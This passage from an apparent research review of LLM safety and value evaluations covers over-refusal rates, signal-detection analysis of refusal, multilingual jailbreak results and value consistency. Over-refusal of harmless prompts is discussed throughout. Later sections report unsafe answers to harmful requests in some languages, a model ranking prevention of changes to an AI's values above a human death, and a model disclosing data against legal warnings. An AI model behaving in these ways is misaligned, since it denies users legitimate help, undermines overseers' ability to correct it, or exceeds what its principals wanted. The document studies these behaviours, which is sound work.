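Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89), so ranking models by either rate gives a similar order. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the trade-off. Over successive versions, its refusal rate on the harmless Hard-1K prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

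Hard-1K consists of prompts that models had refused, so its scores cannot be used to estimate how often models mistakenly refuse ordinary users. Some of its prompts may also be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass their filter are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Selecting the prompts that models refuse could make that share higher in Hard-1K.

A refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than from the model itself. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The classifier therefore made nearly three-quarters of the refusals. Word frequency in the model's pretraining data cannot explain the classifier's decisions, so an evaluator should record the two kinds of refusal separately.

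### Separating discrimination from the threshold for refusing

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, combines the two refusal rates. It assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

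d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful requests and the average from harmless ones, measured in standard deviations of that evidence. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

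Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in familiar wording but only 80% in unfamiliar wording. The meaning of that fall depends on the harmless requests:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar wording, if discrimination falls | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar wording, if only the threshold moves | 80% | About 4% | 2.56 | 0.44 |

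If refusal of harmless requests rises to 20%, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, perhaps because it misunderstands the rare words. If it falls to about 4%, the model separates them as well as before but refuses both less often, which could happen if the familiar wording had been prompting refusals regardless of harm. A test with only harmful requests would show the same 10-point familiarity gap in both cases.

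Real results will often show changes in both d′ and c. If refusal of harmless requests stayed at 10%, d′ would fall to 2.12 and c would rise to 0.22. The evaluator needs enough items to distinguish these cases. With 200 requests of each kind in each wording, the fall in d′ from 2.56 to 1.68 has a standard error of about 0.22. With 50 of each kind, the standard error is about 0.45, and the fall is barely significant.

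A rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. With this correction, the highest possible d′ depends on the size of the test. A model that makes no mistakes gets about 3.7 on a test with 15 requests of each kind and about 5.6 on a test with 200 of each kind, so comparisons should use equal numbers of requests.

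Applying the corrected formulas to the full refusals in Röttger and colleagues' results gives:

| Model in 2023 | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
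| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt mainly moved its refusal threshold, since the change in discrimination (d′) is within sampling error. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral moved the threshold much further and seems to have improved discrimination too.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports a larger experiment that supports the importance of the threshold. It tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in c (the threshold for refusing) but only 8% in d′ (the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones). The choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′. Every model refused more readily when the system prompt emphasised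 refusing than when it emphasised answering. A familiarity study should therefore use the same system prompt throughout, because a threshold shift caused by the prompt could be mistaken for an effect of wording.

Their results for the newest models are less certain. They tested ten open models on 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30.

These formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for harmful and harmless requests. If it varies more for harmful ones, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* therefore adds a check that doesn't need this assumption. The check compares refusals of the same requests under two conditions, separately for the harmful and harmless sets. An evaluator can do the same with matched pairs if both sets have familiar and unfamiliar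 versions of each request.

### How much one word can change refusal

In one version of Zhang and colleagues' synonym experiments, described at the start, all eight models answered the same texts. To find out how alarming words affect a model internally, the researchers added 24 pairs of words to 96 prompts. Each pair matched an alarming word with a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two words to get a direction associated with refusal.

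They used this direction to find the word that contributed most to refusal in each harmless OR-Bench prompt a model had refused, and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. As a control, they replaced a word that had little effect on the activations with a synonym. Each model answered every version ten times.

Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the one influential word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing the control word changed the rate by at most 2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The control matters because the researchers had selected prompts that the models refused, and some of these would probably draw fewer refusals on a second attempt by chance. That would have lowered the refusal rate for the control replacements too.

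But many of the synonyms changed the request. An independent language model accepted only 61% of the edited prompts as asking for the same thing, compared with 86% for the control edits. A second, more lenient model accepted 79% of the edited prompts. Among the prompts the first model accepted, over-refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. This is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone, although no humans checked the meanings. The tests covered only English and models with up to 27 billion parameters.

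Wording also affects refusal of harmful requests, so an evaluator should vary it in both halves of the test.

A word's frequency alone doesn't determine its effect on refusal. "Kill", for example, is common but can still provoke a refusal. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing how frequency relates to refusal in an analysis of 71,583 words. They added each word to harmless prompts, measured how far it moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards refusal, and tried to predict this shift from properties of the word.

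The analysis included frequency only in combination with the word's length and number of tokens, and the three together explained 17% of the variation. The model's initial numerical representation of the word, which reflects much of what it has learned about the word's use, explained 53%. Frequency alone probably explains less than 17%, and the analysis does not show whether common or rare words cause larger shifts. The shifts in this analysis were also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since their rank correlation with changes in refusal on new prompts was 0.55.

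The models also responded to different words. When the researchers ranked words by their effect on each model, the other seven rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. A general frequency list is the same for every model, so it cannot explain these differences by itself. The words with the strongest effect on Qwen3.5-4B were mostly sexual terms, slurs and names for violent crimes.

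An evaluator could separate alarm from frequency by crossing them. Take the harmless question "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?":

| | Common word | Rarer word |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | kill | slay |
| Mild | remove | uproot |

If a model refuses both alarming versions ("kill" and "slay") equally often and answers both mild ones ("remove" and "uproot"), the words' associations are causing the refusals. If it refuses "slay" and "uproot" more often than "kill" and "remove", word frequency or odd phrasing may matter. A reliable test would need many such sets, with raters to confirm that each rare word is as alarming as its common counterpart.

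### Exposure in pretraining and in safety training

Röttger and colleagues suspected that safety training causes over-refusal. If words such as "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in the training data, a model might learn to refuse requests that contain them. They called this lexical overfitting but could not check it, because the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral had not published their training data.

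Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested a version of this explanation by controlling the safety training. They took four open models that had received only pretraining and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. In one condition, the response began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explained the danger. In another, it contained only the explanation.

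Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of XSTest's harmless questions when trained on explanations alone, compared with 39% when trained on explanations that followed the stock refusal. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 75% and 49%. Refusal of harmful requests changed much less. Llama still refused 98% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but its refusal rate on a second harmful set, MaliciousInstruct, fell from 98% to 94%.

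When XSTest's harmless questions are combined with AdvBench's harmful requests, Llama's d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.6. With MaliciousInstruct, d′ rises only to 2.1, and c rises from about −1.2 to −0.5. Removing the stock refusal therefore seems to have both improved discrimination and moved the threshold, but the size of the improvement depends on which harmful requests the evaluator uses.

The stock phrase made the model answer fewer harmless questions partly because it was repetitive. Llama answered only 44% of them when trained on responses that all began "Thank you for asking!" before the explanation. It answered 55% when trained with 15 different refusal statements instead of a single fixed one.

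Kim and Kim then tied the refusal statement to individual words. They chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained five models on the same 256 harmful requests. For each model, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose request contained one chosen word. They tested every model on 50 harmless questions about each word. The middle column below averages the four models for which the refusal statement was tied to a different word:

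| Word in the harmless question | Answered, no refusal statements in training | Answered, statement tied to another word | Answered, statement tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

The last two columns provide the fairest comparison, because all the models in them were given some refusal statements. Tying the statement to a word lowered the share of questions answered by 6 to 16.5 points, or 11 on average. Some of these differences are small (6 points is only three of 50 questions), but all five are in the same direction. For questions about money, the rate fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was tied to "money", but it also fell by 18 points when the statement was tied to any other word, so only 6 points of the drop depended on the word "money".

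All these models had the same pretraining, so "shoot" appeared equally often in their pretraining data. The differences came from how safety training linked the word to refusal.

Kim and Kim did not vary pretraining frequency, so their experiment doesn't show that it is irrelevant. A further experiment could select common and rare words from an open pretraining corpus, then randomly assign half of each group to appear with refusal statements in safety training. This would estimate the effects of pretraining frequency and of pairing with refusals, and show whether a model learns to associate a stock refusal more easily with a rare word. In an observational study, the evaluator should measure each item's familiarity from pretraining separately from its association with refusal in later training.

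### Safety in ten languages

Comparing languages is a natural way to test whether models are less safe on unfamiliar text. The web contains far more English than Swahili or Javanese, and earlier work had found that models answered harmful requests more often in such languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested this on MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine other languages. It covered 16 models from five developers, most of them at four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Running every prompt ten times in each configuration produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged their safety, and agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

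To separate the possible causes of an unsafe response, the researchers fitted an extended latent-trait model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]))

The subscripts stand for prompt i, configuration j and language L. The symbol δ has a different meaning here from the familiarity effect in the earlier formulas. The parameters are:

- θ_j is the configuration's general disposition to respond safely, measured in English.
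- δ_jL is how much safer or less safe that configuration is in language L than in English.
- β_i is the difficulty of the prompt in English. A harder prompt is one that models less often handle safely.
- γ_L is the additional difficulty of the language, shared by all prompts and configurations.
- τ_iL is the additional difficulty of one prompt in one language. This is the study's measure of differential item functioning (DIF).
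- α_i is the prompt's discrimination, written a in the earlier two-parameter model.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. Suppose α = 1, θ = 1.3 and β = −1. The chance of a safe response in English is then 91%. In a language with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2, it falls to 86%. If the prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, it falls to 45%.

The responses alone cannot separate γ from the average of δ, just as they cannot separate a shift in every item's difficulty from a shift in the trait. The split between γ and δ therefore depends on the statistical model's prior assumptions.

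Unlike in the HarmBench audit, one trait explained most of the differences between configurations, so a single θ is reasonable here. For a language left out of the fitting, the statistical model still ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Much of what determines safety on these prompts therefore carries over between languages.

### The anchors and their limits

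The usual purification procedure left no anchors, because almost every prompt shifted in at least one language. The researchers instead excluded prompts that nearly all or nearly no configurations handled safely, then compared the remaining prompts' difficulty and discrimination between English and each other language with Lord's chi-square test. They used the 40 prompts with the smallest average differences as anchors, with a prior that kept their τ values close to zero without fixing them there. For the other 275 prompts, a looser prior drew most values towards zero while allowing a few large ones.

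Simulations showed when this method works. The researchers gave half the prompts a false shift in difficulty and counted how many of them the method selected as anchors:

| Direction of the shifts | Shifted prompts among the 40 anchors | Expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Half easier, half harder | 4% | 50% |
| Mixture based on the real estimates | 27% | 50% |
| All harder | 60% | 50% |

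Like purification, the method can select affected prompts as anchors when most prompts shift in the same direction. The values of τ are therefore more useful for finding unusual prompts than for measuring an effect that nearly all prompts share.

### The configurations that were least safe in English

English had the highest rate of unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The pattern is visible in the raw rates, so it doesn't depend on the choice of anchors. With other reference languages the count was 19 to 22, and with a second set of prompts, XSafety, it was 22 of 53.

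Six of the 16 underlying models is a better summary than 22 of 61, because four settings of one model are not four independent cases. Most of the six come from one developer. Even so, a simple rule that rare text is unsafe would predict the same order of languages for every developer whose training data contains more English than Swahili.

A model could appear safe in Bengali because it did not understand the request. The researchers checked this for Grok by having GPT-4.1 mini label responses that showed a failure to understand the language. Such responses made up 2.2% of the total in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing them, along with requests that the provider's interface had blocked, hardly changed the results:

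| Language | Failure to understand | Unsafe responses | Unsafe responses after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The audit rules out obvious failures better than subtle ones. If Grok refused a Bengali request it only partly understood, the audit would count the refusal as genuine. Asking Grok to restate the request would test its understanding more directly.

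Poor translation explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ. But a few bad translations had large effects. Six of the prompts with the most extreme values were severely mistranslated, and some of these had lost their harmful meaning altogether. Native speakers also found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to a US institution, in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values.

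Some results fit an effect of unfamiliarity. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Responses in languages with less text online also varied more between runs. Unfamiliarity may therefore make behaviour less predictable without always making it less safe.

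The study cannot show why Grok was safer in Bengali, partly because MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful requests. Grok might have recognised harm better in Bengali (a change in d′), or it might have refused more of everything (a change in c). Testing harmless prompts in each language would distinguish the two. MultiJail may already contain a few, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading.

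Language is also an imperfect proxy for pretraining frequency because safety training may cover languages unevenly. If a developer pretrained a model on little Bengali but translated many refusals into it for safety training, Bengali would be rare in pretraining yet closely associated with refusal. The reverse could happen in English if the developer also trained the model heavily to be helpful in English. The researchers suggest that developers' different aims for safety and helpfulness may explain the pattern, but they did not test this. Because these models are closed, outsiders cannot count how much of each language went into pretraining or safety training.

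## Value consistency: telling a stable value from a memorised questionnaire

A model that favours honesty every time an evaluator asks about it may have a stable tendency to do so, or it may have learned the approved answer to that question. Evaluators look for the difference by checking whether the answer survives four kinds of change:

| Consistency across | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
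| Wordings | The words, but not the situation | "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" and "Is deceiving a friend wrong?" |
| Scenarios | The situation, but not the value at stake | Deceiving a patient and deceiving a customer |
| Languages | The language of the question | The same question in English and Spanish |
| Contexts | The task the model is performing | Answering directly, and answering while drafting a news article |

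A model can easily give consistent answers to reworded questions from memory. If it has learned to answer "strongly agree" to "It is important to help people", it would probably give the same answer to close rewordings, because they resemble the text it learned. Consistency across new scenarios is better evidence of a value, because a scenario in which helping someone requires a sacrifice is harder to answer from memory.

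Consistency alone is also not enough, since a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) requires that a model's choices stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and that they be sensitive to changes in those features. A model that has memorised its answers can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, so an evaluator has to test both.

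### How well models know the questionnaires

Psychologists measure people's values and personality with standard questionnaires called inventories, and many researchers now give the same inventories to language models. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, a paper they later revised, tested how well 21 models knew four of them. The inventories cover personality, values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The researchers looked for three kinds of memorisation:

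- Item memorisation: the model can reproduce a statement from the inventory's name and the item's number, or supply a missing keyword.
- Evaluation memorisation: the model can match each statement to the trait it measures, and each response to its score.
- Target score matching: the model can choose the response that earns a requested score.

| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
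| Reproducing a statement (similarity in meaning) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait |
| Supplying the keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | None established |
| Matching statement to trait (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 for guessing among five traits |
| Matching response to score (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Earning a requested score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

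F1 measures classification accuracy, with 1 being perfect. The average of 0.94 is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because guessing is too low a baseline. Someone who had never seen a personality inventory could probably work out that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is about extraversion, and that "strongly agree" gets an extreme score. These tests therefore measure both memory and ordinary comprehension. Newly written statements about the same traits would be a better control. If models classified those just as well, the 0.94 would not be evidence of memorisation.

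Asking a model to reproduce a questionnaire statement from its number is a purer test of memory. On this test, the average model's reconstructions were about as close to the real statements as the baseline, a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 scored well above the baseline, so contamination may range from slight to considerable across models.

Memorising a questionnaire may not change how a model answers it. Han and colleagues leave memorisation's effect on scores to future work. An evaluator could measure it by giving both people and models the published statements and new ones about the same traits. If people averaged 3.8 points on each set, while a model averaged 4.7 on the published statements and 3.9 on the new ones, the model's 0.8-point gap would be evidence of distortion. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) could then identify the statements responsible.

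*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found little sign that models had memorised Lithuanian versions of psychological inventories. Of 37 models, 22 never recalled an item, and the highest recall rate was 4.7%. Recall had a correlation of −0.04 with the score the study used to rank models as substitutes for human respondents. Recall was so close to zero in every model that a large correlation was unlikely anyway, but the low rates themselves make it unlikely that memorised Lithuanian wording explains the ranking. The models may still have learned the English versions.

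### Naming a dilemma and describing it

Famous dilemmas raise the same problem as published questionnaires, and some experiments have relied on models' knowledge of them. One prompt from a 2025 experiment was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by a request for a yes or no and the number of deaths. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, compared this prompt with one that described the scenario in full. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered yes 14% of the time when the prompt only named the dilemma and 100% of the time when the prompt described it.

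Most of the gap came from refusals and unclear answers. With the named version, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, and otherwise said yes and no about equally often. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the advisory question "Should I...?", but that explanation seems incomplete because the described version asked the same question. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models were much more consistent, saying yes 86% to 100% of the time across four versions of the prompt.

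The models were less consistent on the footbridge dilemma, in which saving five people means pushing one to their death. The smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, endorsed pushing 2% of the time when the prompt named the dilemma and 71% of the time when the prompt described it. The gap arose mainly because o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the named versions and none of the described ones. Consistency on one famous dilemma is therefore weak evidence of consistency on another.

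Nine days earlier, GPT-4o had said yes to the same named prompt 30% of the time, so an evaluator should run all versions of an item in the same session. The evaluator should also describe each dilemma in full and report refusals separately from answers.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Schröder and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can appear consistent because it misses a change in meaning. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either 30 original moral scenarios or the edited versions, which served earlier as an example of a positive control, and had four models rate both sets. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Llama trained further on human responses to psychology experiments.

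| | Correlation between original and edited ratings | Average change in rating (points) | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, edited scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

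On the original scenarios, every model agreed almost perfectly with people. The edits roughly halved that agreement for the two GPT models. One scenario described working on a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners", and the edit changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully". People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's moved from 3.86 to 3.81. An evaluator who treated the edited scenarios as paraphrases would have ranked GPT-4o-mini the most consistent of the four, with a correlation of 0.99.

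Some of the edits are odd, which complicates the comparison. In one, a person closes an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and in another, someone offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. People usually disagreed more about the edited scenarios than about the originals, so their average is not always a good standard. All four models are now old. After correction for multiple tests, the correlations for Llama and Centaur also did not differ significantly from the human one.

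Schröder and colleagues suspect that the original scenarios resemble text common in training data, but they did not count how often such text occurs. A model that is insensitive to small edits in any text would produce the same results. Making equally small edits to newly written scenarios would distinguish the two explanations, because only an effect caused by familiarity should shrink.

Many models respond to morally relevant changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then made the benefits of breaking it explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option.

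They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's choices shifted most when the person affected was close to them (12 points), while for most models the largest shift came when the benefits were explicit. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on half of the originals, but when a stranger became a relative or friend, its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.09. This estimate is imprecise because it uses only 20 scenarios, but a high score on fixed dilemmas does not show that a model will respond appropriately when the facts change.

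### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Newer models seem fairly steady when only the wording of a typical dilemma changes. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. In one case, the choice is between continuing intensive care for a very premature baby, as the parents wish, and providing comfort care.

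To test the effect of wording, the researchers separated each case into neutral background and phrases that express values, such as the patient's wishes. They paraphrased those phrases at five intensities, aiming to change between 20% and 100% of the words. In another version they reversed the values, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times. A flip is an answer that differs from the model's usual answer to the original case.

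| Version | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original case, asked again | 3% |
| Paraphrased, at each of the five intensities | Below 9% |
| Values reversed | 23% |

The flip rate rose only slightly with the amount of rewording, and the paraphrases did not differ significantly from the repeated originals in a rank-based test. The sharp rise after the reversal shows that the models were not simply ignoring the phrases. The models are also unlikely to have memorised the exact items, because a language model drafted the cases and physicians then rejected more than half of those they reviewed and edited many of the rest. However, the drafts started from cases in the medical literature, so some of the situations may have been familiar.

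The 23% is harder to interpret than the low rates for paraphrases. The models kept their usual recommendation in the other 77% of trials, even though the values had been reversed. Some recommendations should have stayed the same, because a reversed preference may not outweigh the clinical facts, but we can't tell how many without physicians' answers to the reversed cases. The experiment therefore shows that the models respond to values, but not whether they respond enough.

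Stable recommendations also don't imply a stable ranking of values. Chandak and colleagues used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each of 12 models gave to autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight physicians then relabelled which values each recommendation served. With the new labels, the full ranking stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, even though their choices had not changed. An evaluator can therefore be more confident that a model will repeat a recommendation than that it ranks autonomy above justice.

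Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results on Reddit dilemmas support the same conclusion, since trivial edits changed verdicts only slightly more often than asking again did. They chose posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with training data, so memorisation probably does not explain this stability. The way they asked for the verdict had a much larger effect. When structured prompts differed only in the order or placement of the instructions, just 67.6% of verdicts agreed, so the order and placement need to be the same for familiar and unfamiliar items.

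Libert and colleagues found much larger effects of paraphrasing. Nine models acted as agents in three scenarios, such as deciding whether to stop a chemical leak before a legal review had finished. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran each combination 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase than under another at the same severity. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. If five paraphrases all had a true rate of 50%, chance would typically produce a spread of about 12 points, which is too little to explain these differences.

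The two sets of results are compatible. Chandak and colleagues report an average over 50 cases, while the 99-point figure is the largest of 15 spreads for one model (three scenarios at five levels). A model that is steady on most dilemmas but easily swayed by wording on a few would produce both figures. Libert and colleagues also paraphrased whole scenarios, whereas the clinical experiment left the background unchanged. An evaluator should report both the average effect of paraphrasing and the worst cases, because an average of 9% could hide a few dilemmas where wording decides the outcome.

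Libert and colleagues' results also show that a model can have either stability or sensitivity without the other. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details a customer asked for, however sensitive the data. It sometimes did so even after the company's legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. In the runs where everyone involved favoured one option, it chose that option only about 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern in the same scenario, performing almost perfectly when everyone agreed and erratically when they did not.

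### One political questionnaire in three languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a question, so it is one way, though perhaps not an ideal one, to test whether a value depends on wording. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, to five models in English, Spanish and French. In both Spanish and French, four or five of the ten pairs of models were in a different order than in English on each axis. Some of these pairs were nearly tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were only 0.064 points apart on the social axis in English.

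The researchers then reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table gives some of the differences from English on the economic scale, where a positive number means further to the right:

| Model and language | Official wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French | +4.78 | +2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish | +2.13 | −0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, French | +0.31 | −0.50 |
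| Qwen-2.5, Spanish | 0.00 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish | −1.72 | −1.56 |

GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and Qwen-2.5 gained a shift to the left. Several estimates changed sign, though no clear shift in one direction became a clear shift in the other. Some differences between languages remained, such as GPT-3.5's large shift in French. An evaluator who had used only the official wording would have drawn several wrong conclusions about how language affects these models.

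Part of the change came from the English version. Rewording it moved four of the models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which also changed every comparison with English. Memorised answers to the official English statements could explain this, but so could small changes in meaning introduced by the German translation. If memorisation were the main cause, and models knew the English version best, rewording should change the English answers most. The correlation between answers to the official and reworded statements was 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. This order is consistent with memorisation, but the differences are so small that they are only weak evidence for it.

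Broad conclusions were more robust. Under the official wording, all five models were left of centre on the economic scale in every language, and 14 of the 15 results were on the libertarian side of the social scale. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Weeber and colleagues (2026), who used statements from voting-advice websites and found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. Language effects may therefore depend heavily on the questionnaire.

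### Preferences that change with the task

The task surrounding a question can matter more than its wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of options in five contexts: with no task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture, beauty and democracy. The researchers then tested how often each kind of change produced a significant difference in the choices of Llama-3.3-70B:

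| What changed | Significant differences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 comparisons | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Randomness setting (temperature) | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the 5% significance level, about 5% of tests would come out significant by chance alone, so temperature seems to have had no effect. Context had significant effects in all five models, but the comparison with paraphrasing covers only one of them.

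In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and an AI system avoiding shutdown. The order of the outcomes was nearly the same in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96. The relative sizes of the preferences were much less stable. The researchers calculated exchange rates, such as how many dollars a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the effect of noise. Between two contexts, the rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.55.

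Some reversals involved clearly important outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region. It did so for six of seven regions in the school-essay context, two in the video-blog context, and none in the other three contexts.

These shifts do not necessarily mean that the model's values changed. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to write, and Trhlik and colleagues did not distinguish this from a change in preference. Unfamiliarity probably does not explain the shifts either, since news articles and Reddit posts are both common on the web. Asking the question without a task also did not give a neutral result. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, the rankings without a task differed from those in the other contexts more than any except Reddit's did. A claim about a model's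 values should therefore name the context in which the evaluator measured them.

### An item set that tests both sides

The experiments above each cover part of what an evaluator needs. Some paraphrased dilemmas without reversing them, others reversed familiar scenarios without a new set for comparison, and the reversals were often much smaller edits than the paraphrases. The following design combines the missing parts:

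1. Choose 60 stock dilemmas from published sources and write a new counterpart for each, with the same structure, stakes and response options. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) offers a precedent, with 15 versions of the trolley problem that keep the choice between five deaths and one but change the mechanism. Confirm with the familiarity measures described earlier that the new dilemmas really are less familiar.
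2. Write four edited versions of every dilemma, using both small edits and full rewrites, some that keep the meaning and some that reverse the right answer.
3. Have at least 20 people answer each version, with nobody seeing two versions of the same dilemma. Keep a dilemma only if at least 80% give one answer to the original and both same-meaning versions, and at least 80% give the opposite answer to both reversed versions.
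4. Run every version ten times in the same session, and run the original ten more times to measure random variation. Record refusals separately.
5. Calculate two rates for stock dilemmas and again for new ones. The stay rate is the share of same-meaning versions on which the model's most common answer matches its answer to the original. The move rate is the share of reversed versions on which its most common answer changes.

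Take the new dilemma in which a canal operator can divert a surge of water away from five workers and towards one. Its four edited versions could be:

| | Same meaning | Right answer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | "A failed gate" becomes "a broken gate" | "Five" and "one" change places |
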